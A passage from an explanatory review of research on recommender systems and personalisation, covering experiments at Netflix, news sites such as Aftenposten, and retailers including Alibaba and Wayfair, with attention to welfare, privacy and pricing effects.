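The total gap is 30 − 1 = 29. Selection accounts for 15 of it, exposure for 2 and targeting for the remaining 12. In the study itself, selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

Selection should not count as a benefit of the recommendation, since those people would have watched without it. The recommendation's effect on the viewers Netflix picks consists of exposure and targeting. Targeting, which means showing each title to the right people, makes up about 86% of that effect (41.9 ÷ 48.7). With matrix factorisation, the model's estimates for selection, exposure and targeting are roughly equal, which suggests that much of the progress since then has come from better targeting.

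The size of the targeting share depends on the model's assumption that prominent display gives a title the same bonus for every viewer. Under this assumption, people respond differently to a recommendation only because their tastes and the other titles on offer differ. The model can't represent a case where some viewers trust Netflix's suggestions and others ignore them. Zielnicki and colleagues say readers should keep this approximation in mind.

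### Which titles and creators gain

Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. A big hit appeals to so many people that it matters less whom Netflix shows it to. An obscure title may have too few potential fans for the system to find them. A moderately popular title, such as a good series about competitive baking, appeals to a fairly large group but not to most other people, and many in that group might never find it on their own. This goes against the "long tail" idea of the 2000s, which held that online recommendations would help niche works most. Targeting also helped series somewhat more than films, and children's titles more than others.

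The current system also spreads viewing over more titles than the older methods would. Zielnicki and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding up the squares. If four titles have 25% each, the result is 0.25, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. They estimate that replacing the current system with a popularity list would raise this index by 42.5%, and that matrix factorisation would raise it by 37.5%. Random recommendations would lower it by only 2.5%. The current system therefore spreads viewing nearly as widely as random recommendations would, while producing much more viewing.

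In Spotify's podcast experiment, personalised suggestions also gave less popular podcasts a larger share of streams. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, the suggestions lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, from 0.692 to 0.642. Smaller creators benefit on both Netflix and Spotify, but each person's own listening could still become narrower, which the Netflix index does not measure.

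### What it is worth to Netflix

People often value Netflix's recommendations at $1 billion a year. The figure comes from a 2015 article by two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, who estimated that personalisation saved the company more than that each year, largely by keeping subscribers from cancelling. This was the company's own estimate, and it is now dated because it describes a smaller Netflix that used older algorithms. Netflix now has over 300 million subscribers, according to Kellogg Insight.

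Zielnicki and colleagues give an updated comparison but no new monetary figure. By Netflix's internal estimates, going back to matrix factorisation today would cost about as much money as going from matrix factorisation to a popularity list would have cost in 2015. Outsiders can't check these estimates because they are confidential. The estimates also measure the company's gain, so they are little help in working out how much of the benefit goes to viewers.

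### Whether viewers are better off

The Netflix researchers expect that people who stay subscribed longer are generally better off, but they decline to claim a gain in welfare because the display bonus in their model doesn't distinguish between the reasons a recommendation changes what someone watches. A recommendation may help a viewer by introducing her to a film she will love, or it may just be the easiest thing to click on when she is tired.

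Guy Aridor, one of the economists on the Netflix study, had earlier worked on an experiment that tried to separate the two effects. The experiment, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), ran on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that suggests films based on users' ratings. MovieLens doesn't show films or sell anything, so it has little reason to recommend films that suit the site more than its users.

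For each of about 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups. Films in the control group got no special treatment. For films in the exposure group, a survey showed users the title and poster and asked them to guess how they would rate the film. Films in the recommendation group could appear both in the survey and in the site's eight "top picks". The experiment ran for about six months in 2021.

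Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation by a further 1.8 points, to about 3.2%. These results use the stricter of two measures of viewing, which tries to exclude films people had seen before the experiment. With a simpler measure based on ratings alone, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. The simpler measure probably exaggerates the effect of exposure, because the survey prompted people to rate films they had already seen.

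Recommended films also got more visits to their details pages, up 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone made no difference. This suggests that the recommendations prompted people to find out more. On average, recommendations did not make users more certain about how good a film would be, but they did when users had been very unsure at first. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that information had a stronger influence than exposure, particularly among less experienced users.

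This is better evidence of a benefit to users than a rise in plays, since information can help people choose well. But it doesn't measure satisfaction. The researchers deliberately compared films with nearly equal predicted ratings, so the experiment can't show whether recommendations led people to films they liked more than those they would otherwise have watched. Users' guesses did match their later ratings on average, which suggests that they weren't generally disappointed. The participants were also unusual in that all had volunteered and had rated more than 100 films.

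Researchers could value personalisation more directly by asking people what they would pay for it. In a choice experiment, they might offer subscribers the same catalogue with a personalised homepage for £11 a month or a plain one for £9, then vary the prices. If subscribers were evenly split at a difference of £2, then £2 would be a rough estimate of what personalisation is worth to a typical subscriber. These choices would be hypothetical, so they may not match what people would do with their own money. People may also find it hard to imagine a plain homepage after years of using a personalised one. Neither the Netflix model nor the Spotify experiments provide such an estimate.

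Extra viewing is poor evidence that users benefit, as a recent experiment on a large short-video platform shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to encourage people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a ranking boost to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher among users whose feeds had the boost than in a randomly chosen control group. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

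Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had little data on some users' interest in celebrity videos because it had been showing them fewer than they would gladly have watched. Their responses to the campaign's sleep reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more such videos. The experiment did not compare profiling with no profiling, but it does show a system getting better at predicting what people will watch while working against the campaign's purpose. Watch time alone can't show whether those users were glad to have stayed up.

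## News sites

News is a demanding test for profiling because an editor's front page or a list of the day's most-read stories already gives readers a sensible selection without a profile. Most stories also get the largest share of their clicks on the day they appear, so a recommender system has little time to learn who likes each one.

### Google News

Google News, which gathers stories from many publishers, was one of the early large services to try personalisation. In 2007 its engineers described a system that suggested stories read by people with similar click histories. To test it, they alternated its suggestions with recently popular stories and counted the clicks on each. Over several months the personalised suggestions got 38% more clicks than the popular stories, as Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*.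 The popular stories did better only occasionally, when a celebrity story was especially popular.

The 38% shows which stories readers preferred when they saw both kinds side by side, not whether they clicked more in total. If the personalised stories got 138 clicks and the popular ones 100, the same readers might have made 238 clicks on a page of popular stories alone.

The 2007 system struggled to recommend new stories because few people had clicked on them yet, and it often recommended entertainment news to people who never read any. In 2010 Google's engineers added a model that estimated each reader's interests from their own clicks and combined this estimate with current news trends. They compared it with the earlier system in a 34-day A/B test on 10,000 users. The click-through rate on recommended stories rose by 30%, but the rate for the homepage as a whole did not rise.

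The new recommendations had apparently taken clicks from the rest of the page. Suppose a homepage gets 100 clicks, 20 of them on recommended stories. If clicks on those stories rise 30%, to 26, and the total stays at 100, the other stories lose 6.

Readers with the new system visited 14% more often, which is better evidence that they liked it. Visit frequency is similar to sessions per user, the measure that Microsoft's researchers preferred for Bing. More visits could also mean more clicks overall, even if readers clicked no more per visit. But both groups had personalised recommendations, so neither the 30% nor the 14% measures how much profiling improves on a list of popular stories.

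In a test at Forbes.com over five months in 2011 and 2012, researchers ran 20 recommendation methods in parallel, using a list of recently popular articles as the baseline. The best method raised the click-through rate by 37% over that baseline, from about 1% to 1.4%, or roughly 4 more clicks for every 1,000 recommendations shown. The researchers found the baseline hard to beat, and the best method needed outside knowledge from Wikipedia to do so.

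### Replacing one of the editor's choices

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared profiling with human editors at a large German news site. The site was free, had over 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from ads. Its editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. In the experimental version, the first three articles stayed where they were and an algorithm picked the fourth from those further down. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and what other people were currently reading to predict which category of news the reader was most likely to click on, then moved up an article from that category.

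The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. The researchers randomised each session rather than each reader, so the same person might see the editor's fourth article in one session and the algorithm's in another.

Across all sessions, the algorithm's choice got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared each reader's sessions only with that reader's other sessions, it got about 4% more. The results differ largely because the second comparison leaves out people who visited only once, and the algorithm did worst with people it had little data on. The 4% gain therefore describes regular readers better than it describes all readers. A site that used this algorithm to fill the slot for every visitor would probably see a result closer to the 1.1% loss.

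Readers with up to about 3 earlier visits clicked more on the editor's choice than on the algorithm's. The algorithm's choice started getting more clicks at around 5 visits, and at 50 it got 18.5% more than the editor's. At first the algorithm could use only the popularity of stories among other readers, which worked less well than an editor's judgment, so its later gain came from personal data.

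Editors also did better when the news was surprising. The researchers found that the algorithm's choices drew fewer clicks on politics on days when the talks to form a German government took unexpected turns in early 2018, and fewer clicks on sport on days when Germans won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. An editor can see at once that a story matters, whereas the algorithm needs people to click on similar stories first.

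The algorithm's success with regular readers is more likely to come from a better match between article and reader than from people liking to feel that a page has been made for them. Claussen and colleagues tested this with 1,413 German internet users, who saw a randomly chosen article with the label "Recommended for you", a label crediting the editor, or no label. The labels made no difference to clicks.

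They also estimated what the site would earn by automating its whole homepage. Starting from 120 million clicks a month and a gain of 3.75% (the 4% before rounding), they calculated about $18,270 a month in extra ad revenue, compared with about $7,200 to employ a data scientist. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the gain on one slot would carry over to every other, including the top stories, and uses the estimate that favours regular readers. The fourth slot gets only about 3% of the site's clicks, so a 4% gain there adds roughly 0.1% to the total, before any effect on the other slots.

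All these figures come from a working paper of January 2021. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) again report that the algorithm can beat the editor on average and that the editor does relatively better when personal data is scarce. They also calculate that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%. They did not test this, but the idea is sensible. A site could show newcomers the editor's choice and switch to the algorithm after a few visits.

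### How much data is enough

In the German experiment, the algorithm improved little once it had data on about 50 of a reader's visits. Some readers had over 1,000 visits on record, but it did about as well for people with far fewer. Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data gives a news organisation some strategic advantage but doesn't seem to be enough to dominate the market.

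The amount of personal data needed also depends on how unusual a reader's tastes are. The algorithm matched the editor even with no personal data for people whose reading was close to the average. It started out worse for people with less common interests, but improved more as they visited more. Having more readers on the site the day before helped the algorithm only with people whose reading was close to the average, since other people's clicks are a poor guide to unusual tastes.

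A programming mistake then showed how quickly a profile becomes outdated. In the first six days of January 2018, the software was still looking for click data under the year 2017, so it found no new clicks and kept using profiles from December. The algorithm's choice had been getting more clicks than the editor's, but now it got 11% fewer, and its performance worsened each day the mistake went unnoticed. The decline was smaller among readers with more visits before January, but their old clicks did not fully make up for the missing new ones.

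The editor's version ran over the same period, so the week's news alone can't explain the drop. The timing may still exaggerate it, because what people read over Christmas could be an unusually bad guide to what they want in the first week of January.

Claussen and colleagues infer that a well-designed limit on how long sites keep personal data could protect privacy with little harm to readers or revenue. This seems right for frequent readers. Someone who visits daily reaches 50 visits in under two months, so deleting anything older should barely affect her recommendations. Someone who visits once a week needs almost a year to reach 50, so the same limit would remove most of what makes his recommendations useful. The researchers did not test deletion itself, and they studied only the fourth article on one homepage, a small part of what a news site might personalise.

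### Aftenposten's front page

Aftenposten, a leading Norwegian newspaper, already used software to order most of its front page when it tested personalisation. Its editors place the first four articles and three or four others by hand, and choose the pool from which software fills most of the remaining positions. Before the test, the software gave every reader the same order, using three scores from 0 to 100. One score is for an article's recent clicks, one for its recency and the news value journalists gave it, and one for its past click-through rate on the front page.

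Holzleitner and colleagues tested a version with an additional score for how well the article fits the reader. It comes from matrix factorisation, applied to subscribers' clicks over the past 21 days and recalculated every three hours. An article's total is a weighted average,

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄),

where each s is a score and each w its weight. The table gives the real weights and, in the last two columns, invented scores for two articles that the hospital clerk might see if she subscribed.

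| | Old weight | New weight | Storm warning | Hospital pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity (s₁) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80 | 60 |
| Recency and news value (s₂) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 60 | 70 |
| Past click-through rate (s₃) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 70 | 60 |
| Fit with the reader (s₄) | none | 0.20 | 30 | 90 |

Under the old weights, the storm warning scores 72.5 and the hospital story 62.5. Under the new ones, the hospital story leads by 68 to 64. The 20% weight limits how much personalisation can change the ranking. An article with a fit of 100 can overtake one with a fit of 0 only if it is less than 25 points behind on the old score. The newspaper's team chose a low weight partly so that readers wouldn't miss major news outside their usual interests.

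The test ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023 and included about 58,000 subscribers using mobile phones. In the results below, an impression means that an article appeared on a reader's screen.

| | Without personalisation | With personalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | about 336,000 | about 339,000 | +1% |
| Impressions | about 641,000 | about 563,000 | −12% |
| Click-through rate | 0.524 | 0.601 | +15% |
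| Seconds spent per click | 103.4 | 105.1 | +1.7% |
| Share of the article read | 48.9% | 48.8% | −0.2% |

The 15% rise in click-through rate came almost entirely from people scrolling past fewer articles to find about the same number to read. Had impressions stayed at 641,000, the extra clicks alone would have raised the rate only from 0.524 to 0.529. The reduction in scrolling was largest for the most active readers, whose daily impressions fell by 19%, compared with 4% for the least active.

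Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as less effort for the reader, which is plausible, because people who scrolled less out of lost interest would probably have clicked less too. The proportion of clicks that readers abandoned almost immediately stayed at 1.5%, so the system doesn't seem to have favoured misleading headlines. That check matters because another study in their review found that low-quality articles on Japan's most popular news app often had high click-through rates, though people were less likely to finish them.

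People spent only slightly more time reading with personalisation. Multiplying clicks per person by time per click gives about 20.3 minutes each over the test without it and 20.9 minutes with it, a difference of about 35 seconds a month. The difference in time per click was not statistically significant when the researchers compared daily averages.

These counts leave out the articles that editors placed by hand, so the extra clicks could have been drawn away from those articles, as Google's improved recommendations drew clicks from the rest of the page. They also leave out articles that nobody clicked on. The click-through rates are remarkably high, at over half of all articles seen, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the rates themselves. Three of the six researchers worked for Schibsted, Aftenposten's owner. The newspaper adopted the system after the test, but the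 researchers have not measured whether it makes subscribers less likely to cancel.

### Variety for each reader and for the audience

Aftenposten's readers spread their clicks slightly more evenly across sections when the page was personalised. The Gini coefficient, which is lower when clicks are more equal, fell from 0.552 to 0.542. On an average day, the personalised group as a whole saw 245 different articles and clicked on 229, while the other group saw 142 and clicked on 128.

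In Germany, the algorithm narrowed each reader's choices. Claussen and colleagues measured this with a sum of squared shares, as in the Netflix study, on a scale where 10,000 means that all of a reader's clicks went to one category. The average was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised it by 6% for the fourth slot. For someone who reads only politics and sport, that is roughly a move from 85% politics to 88%. The effect grew as people visited more often, and it was stronger for readers whose interests were already narrow.

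The results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Aftenposten's coefficient pools the clicks of everyone in a group, so it can fall even if each person reads about fewer subjects, as long as people specialise in different ones. Spotify's podcast experiment found a similar pattern.

The Norwegian results therefore don't show that individual subscribers read more widely, and Holzleitner and colleagues go too far when they expect a better-informed readership from them. They do report that the average share of a subscriber's clicks going to the most popular fifth of articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. But subscribers can read less popular articles without reading about more subjects. A football fan, for example, could move from the big match report to minor ones.

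The designs also differed, which may have affected variety. Aftenposten's old ranking put half its weight on popularity, so adding almost any other factor was likely to move less-read articles up. The German algorithm replaced an editor's choice with an article from the single category it expected the reader to click on most, which very likely narrowed people's reading somewhat. But the algorithm controlled only one slot, so the effect on everything they read was probably much smaller than 6%.

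News sites can also design their recommendation systems to increase variety directly. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a ten-day test on about 1,100 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper, in which researchers adjusted a personalised system to favour more recent articles. Its recommendations became more diverse, with no significant loss of accuracy.

### What readers say they want

News organisations hope that AI will let them personalise news more, partly to win back young people who avoid it, according to *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Respondents to the institute's international survey for the *Digital News Report 2025* were more interested in having a story's format adapted to them than in having stories chosen for them, according to The Fix's *What we learned from Digital News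 Report 2025* (2025).

AI summaries were the most popular format, but only 27% of people were interested in them. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that 24% were interested in translated articles. Publishers were much keener, with 70% of news leaders in an earlier survey by the institute planning to offer summaries and 65% planning to offer translations.

Some of this reluctance may be about AI rather than personalisation. YouGov, a polling company, reports how people in 37 markets thought AI would change news. Its net scores are the share of people expecting more of a quality minus the share expecting less. The score was +29 for being cheap to make and +16 for being up to date, but −8 for accuracy and −18 for trustworthiness. A reader who dislikes the idea of AI in journalism could still be pleased to find a story about her profession near the top of the page,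 without thinking of its placement as AI.

People's answers about features they haven't used also may not predict what they will do. The experiments record what people clicked on, but not whether they were happy with the result. Still, low interest in personalised story selection is consistent with the small effects at Aftenposten, where the main benefit was less scrolling, which few readers would think to ask for.

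Some of the people surveyed worried that personalisation would make them miss important stories. The German and Norwegian sites both reduced this risk by showing everyone the same articles at the top of the page, three in Germany and four in Norway. Whether that is enough depends on how much important news appears further down. Researchers could find out by asking readers in both groups about the week's main events, but neither experiment included such a test.

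## Online shopping and prices

Shops can learn things about their customers that a news site cannot learn about its readers, because customers spend their own money and can return what they don't like. Experiments at Alibaba in China and Wayfair in the United States compared personalised pages with lists of popular products. In both experiments, shoppers bought more when pages were personalised, though the published figures differ enormously, largely because they cover different things.

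### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 555,800 Alibaba customers. On an ordinary day in summer 2019, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random group of them. For the control group, the software still used demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the others, it used only data about products and merchants, so it recommended what was popular.

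The homepage became much less varied. CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Tianshu Sun teaches, reports that the number of different products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000. The top 1,000 products filled 90% of the places. The click-through rate fell by 75%, from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the value of purchases fell by 81%.

That 81% covers only purchases made through the homepage recommendations. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) gives the figure in its abstract without this qualification, as if Alibaba had lost four-fifths of its sales. But customers could also use the search bar, which worked as usual for both groups. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured both channels in the same experiment. The table rescales its averages so that the two channels add up to 100 for customers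 whose data Alibaba used.

| Per customer | Homepage, with data | Homepage, without | Search, with data | Search, without | Both channels, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 52 | 8 | 48 | 51 | 60 |
| Orders | 17 | 2 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Value of purchases | 13 | 2 | 87 | 93 | 95 |

The homepage accounted for only 13% of the value of purchases, so losing most of its sales reduced the total by about 11%. Extra purchases through search offset roughly half of that loss, leaving a combined fall of about 5%. This figure is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 11% to a rise of 1%. The fall of about 9% in the number of orders is more reliable because orders vary less between customers than spending does. Both totals exclude purchases that people reached other than through the homepage or search.

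*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) points out that the test ran for only seven hours. Someone who failed to find a coat at lunchtime and bought one that weekend would count as a lost sale. Over several months, customers might get used to searching, or they might visit less often because the homepage had become dull. Alibaba could also redesign the page. Three of the five researchers in the main study worked for Alibaba.

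### Meeting demand and creating it

Without personal data, the software filled the homepage with products almost anyone might buy. Customers saw more than four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture there, categories that included bin bags and pillows. They then saw 26% more of these products in search results and used general terms in more of their searches, apparently because the homepage had given them ideas for things to buy.

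Clothes almost disappeared from the homepage, where views of them fell 91%, and customers viewed 9% more clothes through search. Across the categories that lost homepage space, people searched more only in the one they had clicked on most in the previous month. Their searches also became longer and more specific, as would be expected if they already knew what they wanted.

These two responses make it harder to tell how much a lost sale harms the customer. A shopper who wants a winter coat has to search for it and may give up. But someone who never sees a lamp, and so never thinks of buying one, may be no worse off without it. The fall in homepage purchases includes both cases, so it measures Alibaba's loss better than its customers' loss.

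### Who lost most

Sun and colleagues found larger losses for niche merchants. According to CKGSB, small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through the homepage, and leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from Sun's former business school, describes large merchants as not significantly affected. That is too strong, because both groups lost most of their homepage sales, although homepage views fell less for large merchants (27%) than for smaller ones (54%).

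USC Marshall reports that browsing and purchases fell most among newer customers, women, and people from smaller cities and towns. CKGSB adds that the change hurt people with low purchasing power.

Removing personal data does not necessarily make a service fairer, because a system that ignores sex can still serve one sex worse. When Alibaba's software could no longer take a customer's sex into account, women lost more than men. One likely reason is that a popularity list suits the average customer, and women buy most women's clothing, which has a narrower market than products such as bin bags. However, the reported losses by sex are for the homepage, and women may have made up some of them by searching.

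It is more surprising that newer customers lost so much, since Alibaba knew less about them and, in the German news experiment, profiling did worst for people with little history. Newer shoppers may depend more on the homepage because they don't yet know how to find things elsewhere on the site. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better when the recommendations got worse.

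### Wayfair's two-year experiment

Wayfair, a US furniture retailer, ran an experiment on 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. One group saw products ranked to fit their browsing history, and the other saw a ranking of bestsellers. Everyone saw bestsellers on their first visit, because Wayfair had no history to use. If someone clicked only on blue dining chairs on that visit, the personalised ranking would put blue chairs near the top when she returned.

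Korganbekova and Zuber, the second of whom worked at Wayfair, give detailed results for 635,267 people who looked at dining chairs. Personalisation had no detectable effect on clicks, but it raised purchases by 2.4%, revenue by 2.1% and profit by 1.5%. Shoppers also used filters slightly less, and buyers took 3.6% fewer days to make a purchase.

These gains are small next to Alibaba's 81%, but they cover everything the shoppers spent on dining chairs, while Alibaba's figure covers only purchases through one part of its site. The baseline was also better, because someone looking at Wayfair's bestselling dining chairs has already shown what kind of product she wants, whereas Alibaba had to guess.

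Personalisation helped small sellers most. Sellers with below-median past revenue earned 20% more, averaging about $475 instead of $396. Sellers that carried fewer products gained 30 to 87%, while those that carried more gained 3 to 6%. Part of these gains probably came from the sellers of a few bestselling products, since revenue per shopper rose by only about 2%.

A retailer could also use a profile to steer people towards goods with higher margins. There was little sign of this at Wayfair. Buyers in the personalised group paid 0.5% more per item, but the profit Wayfair made from each buyer's purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers attribute the rise in its total profit to repeat purchases.

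### Why returns are better evidence than clicks

A fall in returns is good evidence that products suited their buyers better, because people return a chair after they have sat on it and seen it in their kitchen, and returning furniture takes effort. Clicks are weaker evidence because clicking takes almost no effort and people do it before they know much about the product. An attractive but misleading photo can get many clicks. At Wayfair, a count of clicks would have shown no benefit.

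Returns are still a limited measure of customer satisfaction. Some people keep a chair they dislike because they don't want to pack it up again, and returns don't cover people who left without buying.

Korganbekova and Zuber report that returns were 10% lower with personalisation, roughly a fall from 6.1% to 5.6% of purchases, but only among shoppers who bought a product that the software had picked for them. When people in the personalised group bought something else, they returned it about as often as the control group did. Wayfair assigned the rankings at random, but shoppers decided whether to buy a personalised suggestion. Those who did may have been surer of what they wanted, and so might have returned less even without personalisation.

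The results on repeat purchases avoid this problem because they cover all buyers in both groups. Many people buy one or two dining chairs to try before completing the set, so a second purchase suggests that they liked the first. The groups did not clearly differ after a week. Over periods from 30 to 500 days, personalisation raised the odds of a repeat purchase by 2.2 to 3.9%, which means a smaller percentage increase in the probability. The published figure of 2.3% matches the estimate for one year.

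### Deleting history after a week

Wayfair's experiment turned personalisation off completely, but privacy rules often remove only part of a profile. Apple's Safari browser, for example, may delete a site's cookies, the small files that let it recognise a returning visitor, after seven days without a visit. Half of all return visits by people shopping for dining chairs come at least eight days after the previous one, so Wayfair would often fail to recognise a returning customer unless she logged in.

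To estimate the effect, Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on histories cut to seven days, which made its predictions nearly 50% less accurate. They then simulated how shoppers would respond to the worse rankings. In their model, a shopper looks at the products on her screen and decides whether to click, scroll down or leave. By clicking on a product, she learns how good it is and changes what she expects from similar ones. Her welfare, measured in dollars, is what her purchases are worth to her minus the costs of scrolling and clicking.

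Personalised rankings based on full histories were worth about $25 more per purchase to shoppers than bestseller rankings. According to the paper's introduction, deleting history after seven days reduces this to $18, a loss of about 30%. But the loss in its detailed results is only $4.78, which would leave about $20.50. The $18 matches a different simulation, in which Google's Chrome browser blocks cookies that track people across websites and shoppers lose $6.98. Google has since dropped its plan to block these cookies.

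In both simulations, shoppers keep most of the benefit of personalisation, but the losses are uneven. Seven-day deletion costs shoppers who find searching more burdensome $8.51, compared with $1.06 for others. It also reduces smaller sellers' revenue by 8.6%, because the algorithm has too little data on their products and falls back on popular ones.

Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated a way around the restrictions that uses a device's internet address and browsing patterns to estimate which known customer is using it. With this method, the welfare loss is $3.06. They calculate that it recovers up to 56% of lost welfare and up to 73% of small sellers' lost revenue. The 56% comes from comparing $3.06 with the $6.98 loss from Chrome's policy. However, they estimated the $6.98 loss for a different group, shoppers who arrived through ads. Compared with the $4.78 loss from seven-day deletion,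 the method recovers about 36%.

Shriver (2024), in *Discussion of “Balancing User Privacy and Personalization”*, pointed out that if such a method is very accurate, people have no effective privacy. Shops would still recognise someone who uses Safari so that they will forget her. Shriver also thought the simulated losses looked large and asked whether they came from the model's assumptions, such as how it treats the effort of scrolling. The experiment gives this doubt some support, since full personalisation raised revenue by only about 2%.

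### When the retailer also wants profit

A ranking that gives some weight to profit may place a lamp that earns the shop $20 above one that suits the shopper slightly better but earns the shop $5. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) examines how much this harms shoppers. It uses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller ranking for everyone. People searched more and bought more with the personalised rankings.

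More searching can be a bad sign, as the Bing bug showed, so the researchers estimated a model of how people search. They also used the model to infer the retailer's aims from its product rankings. The retailer gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that wanting shoppers to return may give retailers a reason to serve them well. This reason would be weaker for a retailer whose customers have few alternatives.

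Another field experiment, *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, found that recommendations helped shoppers find lower prices and products that fit them better. The benefit was larger in categories where prices and tastes varied more. The model by Besbes and colleagues would predict the result for tastes. The recommendations matched products to one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a personal profile.

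### What happens when hotels change their prices

The studies so far measure how shoppers respond to better recommendations at given prices. If a recommender system sends a seller the customers who like its product most, the seller may be able to charge more. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary Elvis-themed hotel that has to charge everyone the same price. Most travellers see it as an ordinary hotel, but a few would pay a lot to stay there.

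Suppose ordinary travellers would pay up to $120 a night and Elvis fans up to $200, the hotel has enough rooms, and an extra guest costs it nothing. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens for every 100 people who see the listing.

| | Ordinary travellers | Elvis fans | Hotel's income at $120 | Hotel's income at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list for everyone | 90 | 10 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
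| Personalised list | 30 | 70 | $12,000 | $14,000 |

With the same list for everyone, the hotel charges $120 and the 10 fans each get a surplus of $80. If personalisation brings in 70 fans and the price stays at $120, total surplus rises from $800 to $5,600. But the hotel now earns more by charging $200, which reduces the fans' surplus to zero and leads the ordinary travellers to stay elsewhere. Guests as a group are then worse off than before personalisation, even though the site matched them to the hotel better.

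Kaye estimated how large this effect might be using data on 332,344 hotel searches that Expedia, a travel booking company, released for a data science competition. The searches date from November 2012 to June 2013. For about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality.

In the model, a traveller sees a list of hotels with prices and star ratings. Clicking on a hotel takes effort but reveals more, such as the exact location and extra fees. She then books or gives up. She also expects hotels near the top of the list to be better in ways she can't yet see, which gives her another reason to click on them.

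The next part imitates Expedia's ranking software. A hotel that raises its price may lose bookings both because travellers dislike the higher price and because Expedia moves it down the list. The model needs both effects to work out which price earns the hotel most. It also accounts for the fact that a room sold now can't be sold later to a guest who might pay more.

Kaye then trained four new ranking systems, each using more data than the last. The first used only the hotels' features. The second added what travellers had typed into the search form, such as their length of stay and whether they were bringing children. The third added where and when they were searching, and the fourth added their past bookings. For each system, Kaye calculated what would happen when Expedia introduced it, then when hotels changed their prices, and finally when travellers adjusted their expectations about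 the list.

With hotel prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion a year when scaled to all of Expedia's 2013 bookings. After hotels changed their prices, the most personalised system lowered consumer surplus by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotel profits rose by 4.9%, and the number of bookings fell by 4.5%. Travellers lost almost twice as much as hotels gained.

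The dollar figures for Expedia are rough because Kaye simulated the result and analysed only the largest market in the data before scaling up. The data are also more than a decade old. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any site where outside sellers set the prices, including food delivery sites and much of Amazon.

Korganbekova and Zuber left sellers' prices out of their Wayfair simulations because sellers can't tell how much of their traffic comes from personalisation. But a seller can discover that its customers have become less sensitive to price, even without knowing why, by trying a higher price and seeing that sales don't fall much.

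An ordinary A/B test would miss this effect. If a Wayfair seller raised its price because personalisation had brought it keener buyers, shoppers in the control group would normally see the higher price too. Comparing the groups would still show any difference in how well the products suited them, but not the harm from higher prices. A platform could measure that harm by personalising recommendations in some cities but not others, if sellers could set different prices in each. None of these studies did so. There is therefore good evidence that personalisation helps shoppers when prices stay the same, but much weaker evidence that it does when sellers can change them.

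Some of the harm may also fall on people who share no data. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalization and Privacy Choice*, show in a theoretical model that people who share their data often make others worse off because firms react. A traveller who lets a travel site track her may find a hotel she loves, but she also gives the hotel a reason to charge everyone more. More people then share their data than is best for consumers as a whole. In the model, better data security can lower consumer surplus by encouraging more people to share.

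### Personalised prices

In Kaye's model, everyone who looks at the same room for the same night sees the same price. With personalised pricing, a seller uses customer data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested this with a large digital firm. They showed customers random prices to learn how demand varied with their characteristics, then used machine learning to estimate the most profitable price for each type of customer. A second experiment confirmed the predictions.

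The firm had been charging too little to maximise its profit, so the results depend heavily on the baseline.

| Personalised prices compared with | Firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's original single price | +86% | −47% |
| The most profitable single price | +19% | −23% |

The second row shows the effect of personalising prices alone, because the firm could have raised its single price without using personal data. More than 60% of customers paid less with personalised prices than they would have at the most profitable single price.

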